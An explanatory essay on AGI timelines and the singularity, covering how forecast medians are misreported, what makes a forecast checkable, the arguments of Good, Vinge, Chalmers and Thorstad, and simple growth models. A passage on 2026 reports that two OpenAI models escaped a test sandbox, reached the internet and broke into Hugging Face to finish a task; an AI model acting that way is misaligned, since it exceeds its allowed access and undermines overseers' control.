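# Can artificial general intelligence be dated to around 2040, and can the singularity be measured?

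## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. The singularity, as newspapers loosely use the word, is a supposed point after which machines drive progress so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. People have been putting dates on both for decades. A common claim is that experts expect AGI around 2040 and that the singularity will arrive with it or soon afterwards.

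Several recent versions of the claim trace back to one web page from the research firm AIMultiple. In that page, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, the firm's analyst Cem Dilmegani wrote in May 2025 that surveys of AI researchers were "predicting AGI around 2040". ZME Science, a popular science site, reported a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 from the page's collection of 8,590 predictions. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, another retelling from 2025, says scientists expect "the AI singularity" before 2040 and uses that term interchangeably with AGI.

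AIMultiple's page has since changed its estimate. In November 2026, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* dated AGI to between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, while still reporting that most surveys put the 50% mark between 2047 and 2061. The earlier dates come from prediction markets and the heads of AI companies. The 2040 figure, which is older than any of these articles, now falls between the two ranges.

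### Three events under one date

The claim involves three events: people begin serious research aimed at general intelligence, a system with general intelligence arrives, and progress becomes too fast for people to keep up with. None of these guarantees the next. Researchers could work on AGI for a century and fail, and an AGI could arrive that costs too much to run to speed up progress much. Runaway progress might not even need AGI, if a system that was mediocre at most things was excellent at AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, accordingly treats the automation of AI research as a separate threshold from doing most human work.

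Popular accounts often merge the arrival of AGI with runaway progress. Dilmegani does so outright, describing the singularity as "also called Artificial General Intelligence or AGI". The website Emerj did so more subtly in its account of a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. The survey asked when machines would reach a high human level and how long they would then take to go far beyond it. Emerj relabelled these "AGI" and "the singularity", and told its readers that the wording was its own. The hundreds of experts surveyed had estimated the time between two levels of ability, which is compatible with progress that people can follow, but anyone who learned of the result second-hand would think they had dated the singularity.

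A later article, Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, correctly distinguishes AGI from the singularity, describing AGI as its supposed catalyst. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that conflating the two is a "deliberate confusion" that feeds hype. It is hard to establish whether anyone does this deliberately. Whatever the motive, it does harm because an expert's date for one event ends up being used as evidence for another that the expert may think impossible.

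The start of research is even easier to overlook. A phrase like "the age of AGI begins in 2040" could mean that serious work on AGI starts then, or that the work has succeeded by then. The first reading is hard to reconcile with how people in the industry were already talking years ago. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the public scorecard for an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, still lists a 2021 forecast that the company Anthropic would become "a third pole of AGI research". The forecast failed at the time, but a third pole implies two existing ones, so the people who wrote it plainly took AGI research to be under way.

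"AGI arrives" can refer to several events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes productivity or the job market. The gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), so the delays may be shorter for AGI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

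### Narrow, general and superintelligent

Narrow AI performs well on one task or a bounded family of tasks. For example, AlphaStar, which the company DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, beat one of the world's strongest players five games to nil. Its skill at the game was superhuman or close to it, but it could not do unrelated tasks such as answering an email. "Narrow" refers to the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them.

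Standing in for the office manager of a small dental practice for a month is a task that calls for generality. Most of the work is easy. The stand-in has to answer worried patients, spot that a supplier has billed twice, learn the booking software, remember on Thursday what she promised somebody on Monday, and notice when two members of staff have stopped speaking to each other. The job is general because nobody can list all the tasks beforehand, so a builder can't prepare a machine for them one at a time.

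Today's language models are neither clearly narrow AI nor clearly AGI. They do too many things to count as narrow in the way AlphaStar was. But the neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science in 2026 that being good at coding or mathematical proof does not amount to AGI, which would have to be good at all cognitive tasks. Precise definitions of AGI differ on how many tasks "all" should cover and which people the machine must match.

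Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI: a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive domain. The two terms are also sometimes confused. The 2025 Live Science story introduced AGI as a system "with superhuman intelligence", which would make human-level AGI a contradiction. In November 2026 the news site Nextgov ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That headline concerns a different event from the arrival of AGI around 2040. It also describes a different part of a forecast, because "may arrive as soon as" refers to the earliest date that somebody takes seriously, whereas "around 2040" refers to the middle. Someone with 2040 in mind could easily mistake the headline for a thirteen-year revision of that date.

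### What a date in a forecast means

A careful forecaster spreads probability over a range of years rather than giving a single date for AGI. She can report this forecast by naming the years by which she gives AGI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. AI Impacts, a research group that collects surveys on the subject, tabulates them in these three columns. The 50% year is the median date, and it is usually the only one that appears in headlines.

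Suppose an invented forecaster, Vera, gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 90% by the end of 2090. A journalist would write that Vera expects AGI around 2040. She assigns 40% to the ten years from 2031 to 2040, another 40% to the fifty years after that, and the last 10% to everything after 2090, including never. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, each year from 2031 to 2040 gets 4 percentage points and each year from 2041 to 2090 gets 0.8. The decade centred on her median, 2036 to 2045, then has a probability of 5 × 4 + 5 × 0.8 = 24%, so Vera thinks AGI is about three times as likely to miss that decade as to arrive within it.

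Otto gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2038, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2043. His forecast would get the same headline as Vera's, but he puts at least 80% on a window of five years. A government that believed him could schedule its preparations, while one that believed Vera would need to plan both for AGI arriving in the next few years and for it still not having arrived two generations from now.

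Vera's spread is realistic. Dilmegani reports that in January 2026 eight members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a combined probability of 10% that AGI would arrive that year, 50% that it would arrive by 2041 and 90% by 2164.

Nothing that could happen in 2040 would prove Vera wrong, because she gave even odds that AGI would exist by the end of that year. Her Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, would be the same either way. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't", and lower is better. If AGI has arrived, Vera scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If it hasn't, she scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. An arrival in 2029 would count more against her, but it wouldn't prove her wrong either, because she allowed up to a one in ten chance of AGI arriving that early.

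An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. If 2045 ends without AGI, Vera will have given that result a 46% chance and Otto at most 10%, so it should count more than four to one in her favour. Checking whether Vera's probabilities are well calibrated takes many forecasts, because the test is whether about a tenth of the events she gives a 10% chance happen. The newsletter Telling the Future notes that assessing a forecaster normally requires a large sample, and AGI arrives at most once. Sarma and colleagues say one of the field's main weaknesses is that too few forecasts have come due.

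A forecast date quoted without its spread is easy to misreport. The 2025 Live Science story reported that a 2023 survey of 2,778 scientists put AGI at "2040 at the latest". Sarma and colleagues give that survey's median as 2047, so the story had the wrong year and presented a date with even odds as a deadline. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the typical participant gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, but AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?*, from 2024, reports the 50% as the share of participants who thought AGI likely by then. That description would fit a group split between people certain that AGI would arrive by 2040 and people certain that it would not, whereas the survey found that the typical participant was undecided.

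The median of a forecast can look precise even when the forecast is vague, as it does on Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can enter a probability. In October 2025, the Metaculus page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) showed a current estimate of October 2033. A related question shown on the page, about a weaker kind of AI, had a median of 15 August 2027 and a range from March 2026 to March 2031. The *Daily Mail* promised "the exact date" on which technology would surpass human intelligence in the headline of a story linked from the page.

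### What makes a claim datable

*‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for question writers, describes a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. You imagine giving the question to a genuine clairvoyant and ask whether she could give a definite answer. The guide gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that fails. "Will there be AGI in 2040?" fails too, because even if the clairvoyant could see every machine in the world of 2040 and everything those machines did, she would still have to ask what you meant.

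To pass, a claim needs a defined event and an observable test for it, because a definition such as "matches people at all cognitive tasks" does not specify what to observe. It also needs someone to judge the result, since borderline cases are certain, and a stated probability, without which nobody can score the claim.

The *State of AI Report* makes a claim that has a judge but none of the other three. The report grades its own forecasts a year later, and the last of its nine forecasts from 2026 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026) points out in a Korean commentary, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, that in a year's time one person will be able to insist that AGI is already here and another that it is far off, and neither will be refutable. Lee contrasts this with a forecast from the year before, that a major retailer would take more than 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents while spending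 on agent advertising reached $5 billion. The report marked that forecast a miss, but the miss was informative because the threshold showed how little the agents had bought.

Even the checkable forecasts in State of AI Report lack the last requirement, a stated probability. The report counts 33 of the 69 forecasts it has graded since 2018 as hits, or 48%. That would be a fine record if the forecasters had given each forecast even odds, but a terrible one if they had been 90% sure, so readers can't judge it without the probabilities.

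The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) makes a claim that comes much closer. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the institute's own panel agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

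The forecast is conditional, so its probabilities have to be multiplied by the probability of the condition. This gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which puts the unconditional even-odds date somewhere after 2050, although people will quote 2050. The test is also weak, because nobody is going to examine a machine in every occupation. The panel is really forecasting its own future opinion, and it could decide that the test has been met before or after a machine actually meets it.

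Precision also has drawbacks. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that tournament questions must be "rigorously resolvable", and that this makes them small, while the questions people care about are big. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms have to narrow AGI down to something they can verify, and that their dates are probably earlier as a result, because a narrower target is easier to meet. Lee concedes that it might be more honest to leave AGI undefined, because whoever picks the definition has largely picked the date. That is a good reason not to treat any one definition as the true one, but a forecast still needs a definition, since without one nobody could judge whether its date was too early or too late.

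"Experts expect AGI around 2040" meets at most part of one requirement, with the 50% figure that ZME Science kept and others dropped. The half of the claim about the singularity has a bigger problem. Seth told Live Science that people could identify a singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. If he is right, a judge appointed for 2040 could not determine that year whether a singularity was happening, even if it was well under way.

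## What the singularity is supposed to be

Since the 1950s, writers have used "singularity" to mean a transformation of human life, machines designing better machines, a limit on what people can foresee, or a merger of people with their computers. Some of these would be much easier to observe than others, so whether someone in 2040 could recognise a singularity depends on which meaning they use.

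### Where the meanings come from

Writers usually trace the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, based on one sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. Ulam doesn't date the conversation, make clear which of the two men used the word, or mention intelligent machines.

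Live Science credits von Neumann with the idea of a point after which nobody can predict or control technology. Ulam's sentence describes the end of a familiar way of life and doesn't mention prediction or control. Historians could observe such an event much as they observe the Industrial Revolution, well after it had begun and without agreeing on a year.

The statistician I. J. Good added machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and they would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He had already sketched it in *Speculations on perceptrons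 and other automata* (1959), where he thought it might end in utopia or in extermination. In 1965 he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's explosion is a process that starts with a superintelligence, a machine already far better than the cleverest person at everything, rather than with an AGI that only matches people. Good didn't expect the gap between the two to last, because he guessed that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build a superintelligence for twice the money. Someone inside the laboratory could track an explosion by testing each generation of machines and timing how long it took to produce the next, but people outside might see only the results.

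Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, turned the singularity into a limit on knowledge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be the creation of minds greater than human ones. These could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", people linked so closely to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biological improvements to the brain. Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds, faster technology would bring only a glut of riches.

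According to Vinge, science fiction writers ran into the limit first. They used to be able to put the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations placed it in the near future. But the limit can't be total. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor argued that people might predict some behaviour of far greater minds, just as ants could predict some of ours. Vinge himself said a fair amount about life after the singularity, including that superhuman minds would communicate much faster than speech allows and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

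A limit on foresight is hard to date because it depends on who is forecasting and how far ahead. Vinge offered symptoms instead. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would spread faster. He thought the time an idea took to catch on had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, but allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If the singularity failed to happen, the sign would be that computer hardware stopped improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Anyone can check for these signs, but Vinge thought the event itself might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

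The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the word, with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, cites a *TIME* interview in which Kurzweil's singularity is the moment when people merge with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces and become much smarter. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky classes Kurzweil's view as "accelerating change", separate from Good's explosion and Vinge's horizon, but Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. Yudkowsky's label fits better, because Kurzweil treats the singularity as a process with the merger as its milestone. He extrapolates exponential trends, which have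 no break in them, and dates milestones decades ahead. Researchers could observe the merger by counting the people with such interfaces and testing what they can do, but someone would have to decide how many people must have them and how much smarter those people must be.

In everyday use, the singularity is the moment when machines outpace people. This could mean that machines have become more intelligent than people, or that they are improving faster than people can follow. The first would be observable if somebody specified which abilities count. The second depends on who is trying to follow, since most people have long been unable to follow how computers work.

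"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical sense, in which intelligence or speed becomes infinite at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says he isn't sure anyone in the field believes this will literally happen.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats Good's process as the core meaning of the word and sets out the case for it as a formal argument. He uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

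1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long. Every line of his argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. He doesn't count a lack of capacity as a defeater. If the word covered anything that might prevent a singularity, his conclusion would be true by definition.

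The timings in Chalmers's argument are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. If AGI arrived in 2040 and each of the two remaining steps took thirty years, superintelligence would arrive in 2100 and every line of the argument would still be correct. So the argument alone doesn't show that a singularity will come with AGI or shortly afterwards. To show that, Chalmers must also assume that machines above human level will run on much faster hardware than brains and so get through the later steps quickly. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

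Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should manage it faster. Some philosophers and scientists deny that a computer could do everything a brain does. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't require the machine to be a conventional computer. Others, such as John Searle, hold that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Still others think that something non-physical steers the brain and that nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but doesn't consider the matter settled.

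The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers observes that parents already produce human-level intelligence, but can't get above that level by improving the method. Brain emulation has the same problem, because even a perfect copy of a person is only as clever as the person. Machine learning is different, since researchers who have trained one system can improve the algorithm and train it for longer. To reject the premise, an opponent would have to believe that human intelligence is the highest possible, or that people can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more so, and either would be quite a coincidence.

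The argument depends most on its third premise, Good's explosion, in which the first machine above human level designs a better one, which designs a better one, and so on. For the chain to continue, each gain in intelligence has to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

### Whether the chain would continue

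Small differences in the returns on intelligence can greatly change the outcome. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also considers a case in which the gain starts at 10% but halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations followed, these machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer. Both chains start with a 10% gain, so an observer who saw only the first step couldn't tell them apart.

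In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't stop this decline, because the problems are hard no matter who works on them.

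He is probably right that ideas will get harder to find, but progress may not slow down as a result. Chipmakers kept up their pace by spending far more on research, and AI might provide more researchers as well as better ones. Chalmers mentions this possibility, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff raised in 1985. The pace of progress depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the next advance. Suppose one advance lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers at the same cost. If the next advance takes three times as much work, it will take 50% longer than the last. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time. Each researcher has become less productive in both cases.

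Bottlenecks could still limit how much AI speeds up research. A project might need nine months of programming and analysis and one month to train a model. If AI reduced the nine months to nothing, the project would still take a month, so AI could make it at most ten times faster. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to algorithms, and adds that mines, factories and power stations are also hard to speed up. He concludes that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. That seems too strong, because a tenfold speed-up would fit forty years of research into four. This would fall far short of infinite growth, but most people living through it would probably feel that machines had outpaced them.

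Thorstad also objects that computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved only linearly. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. He points out that if intelligence had risen in step with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

The chess and Go evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the rating scale works. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score a hundred. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially by that ratio. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his own argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost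 certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He has to rely on measures that match people's intuitions about what "far more intelligent" means.

Intelligence may not be a single quantity. Marcus thinks that it has many dimensions and that AI has made much more progress on some than on others. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper defines them only by comparison with people and a mouse, but it also offers a version of the argument that doesn't need general intelligence. This version needs only one ability, which might be programming, that helps a machine build successors with more of the same ability. The machine wouldn't have to be at human level overall.

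That repair makes the conclusion less dramatic. An explosion in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only as far as other abilities rise with it, and Chalmers admits that whether they would is an open question. He finds such a link easier to believe for science than for happiness. Recent modellers have narrowed the idea further. Ord notes that, because intelligence is so hard to measure, they often track how efficiently AI uses computing power and end up modelling an efficiency explosion.

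Chalmers has little evidence that skill at designing minds grows with intelligence. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer while an average person of his time designed nothing like it. Chalmers suggests that a fairly small difference between people made a huge difference to what they designed. Thorstad has two good replies. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not design a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater skill at design.

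The argument also depends on nobody stopping the process. Chalmers thinks the process is most likely to fail this way, because people may not want superintelligence and machines may not want successors. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed with him that the American government wouldn't prevent such research, since a foreign power might then get there first. Vinge likewise thought that a law against it could let others get there first. Good recalled a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. This didn't trouble him much, since the machine could still improve itself.

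Chalmers makes a reasonable case that superintelligence would eventually follow AGI if nobody prevented it, but neither he nor Thorstad establishes whether it would follow quickly. That depends on how much further progress each gain in AI produces, which can't be determined by a thought experiment.

### The announcements of 2026

In 2026, several of the people building AI said that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk was among the first. Fortune (2026) reported that on 31 January he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "Just the very early stages of the singularity". By late July he had written that "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity", in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). On 22 November, according to a news item that a forum user reposted as *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026), Musk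 announced that superintelligence had arrived. He also welcomed people to the singularity in a post about a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software.

Musk is using the popular sense, in which machines outpace people. When he declared the singularity under way in July, he claimed only that AI was superhuman at many things. That falls short of Good's threshold, which was to surpass everyone at everything, and safer driving software is an advance in narrow AI. His later claim of superintelligence, in November, would meet that threshold if it were true. Marcus traces similar statements by Musk back to 2017.

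Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that he placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity" in a speech at a company conference in May. Live Science took this to mean that the singularity's early stages had begun, but the phrase could also describe an event that still lies ahead, since foothills come before the mountain. Marcus, who rejects the other announcements, calls this one "safer".

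Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most widely reported claim when he said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He said this was the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table". *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) dates the episode to 25 July. Reporters disagreed about what he meant. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as the point where AI surpasses humans, and The Week as the point where people can no longer keep up. Altman could be right in one of these senses and wrong in the others.

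His own writing suggests a gradual process. In June 2025 he published a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", which Fortune (2025) read as a prediction of a fairly slow takeoff, the phase in which AI begins to improve itself. A Chinese account of the podcast, 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026), reports that he added that everything is growing exponentially and that no single moment feels like the tipping point. This view is closest to Kurzweil's smooth curve, without the merger of humans and machines. It is hard to reconcile with Vinge's singularity, the point at which we have to discard our old models, because the 2025 post also forecast what AI would be able to do in each of the next two years.

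The evidence for a singularity in Good's sense, in which AI builds better AI, is stronger but incomplete. Anthropic says its model Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. But Axios reported in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential", which doesn't imply a special point on the curve.

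Marcus complains that none of the people making these announcements had defined the word, so he tries several definitions himself. He says that humans haven't lost control, because people can still switch the systems off. He simply says that we aren't yet at Kurzweil's merger or at the point where we can't see ahead. He calls the idea that AI has passed Good's threshold "laughable", because by his count it could do at most two of ten expert tasks that he had used in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He made that count soon after Altman's podcast, and it is the part of his case that new models are most likely to overturn. His point about control is weak for a different reason, which is that an engineer's ability to switch off one model doesn't mean anyone could get every company to stop.

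Much of the argument that summer was about an incident OpenAI disclosed days before the podcast came out. During a security test, two of its models had escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material that would help them complete the test. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping was only part of what a singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, blamed poor network security. The incident is worrying because it shows that a company can lose control of a model for a while, but it isn't evidence that the model was improving itself.

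Crowcroft also accepts that AI is slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI, but points out that people have used their tools to make better ones since they worked with flint. Programmers have long used compilers, programs that translate code into a form a machine can run, to build better compilers. This is a good reply to anyone who treats AI-written code as proof of a singularity. It is less effective against Good, because people had to think of each of those earlier improvements, so human thought set the pace. Good's explosion would begin when improvements no longer depended on human thought.

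The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the sense of being at a critical point, which is behind all the announcements, is very bad evidence of being at one. He remarked that an exponential looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. If a quantity doubles every year, the gain over the next year always equals everything accumulated so far, so someone in the tenth year and someone in the thirtieth can both truthfully say that the coming year will bring as much as all of history. Altman's remark that no moment feels like the tipping point supports Seth's objection.

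Seth's argument works only if the curve is exponential, with a constant doubling time. In the fastest version of Good's explosion, each doubling would take less time than the one before, so the curve would look different from different points along it. People could then, in principle, notice the change as it happened, if they had agreed on what to measure.

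## How a singularity could be measured

In the simplest mathematical model of a singularity, one number determines whether growth reaches infinity at a definite date. Let A stand for whatever is growing, such as the capability of AI or the output of an economy, and suppose it grows at the speed

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace. The exponent p measures the feedback, meaning how much faster A grows once there is more of it.

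If p is exactly 1, doubling A doubles its speed, so A grows by the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth, and it has no special date. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles its speed, and the percentage falls as A grows. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, and A becomes infinite at

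t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

where A₀ is the starting value and t* is the time from the start. This is a finite-time singularity.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.3, so A initially grows at 30% a year. If p is 1.5, A becomes infinite after 1/(0.3 × 0.5), or about 6.7 years. If p is 1.1, this takes 1/(0.3 × 0.1), or about 33 years. If p is 1, A never becomes infinite.

| p | A after 3 years | A after 6 years | A after 30 years | When A becomes infinite |
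|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 30 | never |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8,100 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 10 billion | after 33 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 100 | no value | after 6.7 years |

After three years, the curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by only about 4%, even though just the p = 1.1 curve has a singularity. Nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to tell them apart.

The date is also very sensitive to p. The time remaining is 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and the current growth rate. At 30% growth, a p of 1.05 puts the singularity 67 years away and a p of 1.01 puts it 333 years away. A researcher who measured p as 1.1, give or take 0.1, would date the singularity to between 17 years from now and never.

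### Faster than exponential, but with no date

Ord allows for feedback that doesn't follow a power of A by letting the speed of growth be any function f(A), then works out how long A would take to reach infinity. Each small increase in A takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that value of A, so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. If this total is finite, there is a singularity; otherwise, A can grow forever without reaching one.

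Some growth is faster than exponential but still has no singularity. Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A, which produces doubly exponential growth. The logarithm of A, which is roughly its number of digits, grows exponentially. Such a quantity might go from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the year after, but it would be finite in every year. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity increased in proportion to the logarithm of A.

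Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. So the writer most closely associated with the singularity doesn't expect one in the mathematical sense. But only a small difference in speed separates growth that leads to a singularity from growth that doesn't, since a speed proportional to A log A gives no singularity, while one proportional to A(log A)² does.

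A more serious obstacle is that AI improves in steps, because engineers have to build a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite, however large the gains are. When f(A) = A², for example, the continuous equation has a singularity, but the stepwise version grows only doubly exponentially. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reports that models in which inventions combine to make new ones also have singularities only when time is continuous.

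A stepwise process produces a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord illustrates this with a scenario from Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over the work of doubling the speed of computers and runs on those same computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

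Real loops would probably reach a minimum generation time well before that. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's best chip-printing technology takes decades and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can redesign its surrounding software in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a singularity is the normal case, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. This is a good idea, partly because time, unlike intelligence, has agreed units.

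### A threshold that people could observe

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, rule out a strict singularity, in which output becomes infinite, as physically impossible. They also list limits that could slow AI much earlier, including energy, cooling and how small chips can get.

A model with a singularity can still be useful as a warning that the current pattern of growth can't last. Kendiukhov (2020) defends such a model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* as a way to date the change to a different pattern. An observable threshold therefore has to be a large and lasting change in the growth rate.

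One candidate is the jump in economic growth that Growiec and Prettner describe. They argue that once machines can do all essential work, output could grow about as fast as the stock of computing hardware, at 20–30% a year. At 25% growth, the world economy would double in about three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Statisticians could confirm that world output had grown by at least 20% a year for three years in a row, and forecasters could give probabilities that this would happen by 2040. Someone would have to choose the 20% threshold and the three-year period in advance. The new growth would be exponential, so output would not become infinite at any date, and "singularity" would refer only to the shift to faster growth.

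Ord sketches how such a changeover might look from inside AI research. Progress is exponential while people do the work. As AI shortens each generation, the growth rate climbs until the generation time reaches its minimum, and progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. Eventually progress levels off. While the growth rate is climbing, an observer might record growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and conclude that a singularity was coming, but A would be finite at every date even if that pattern continued forever.

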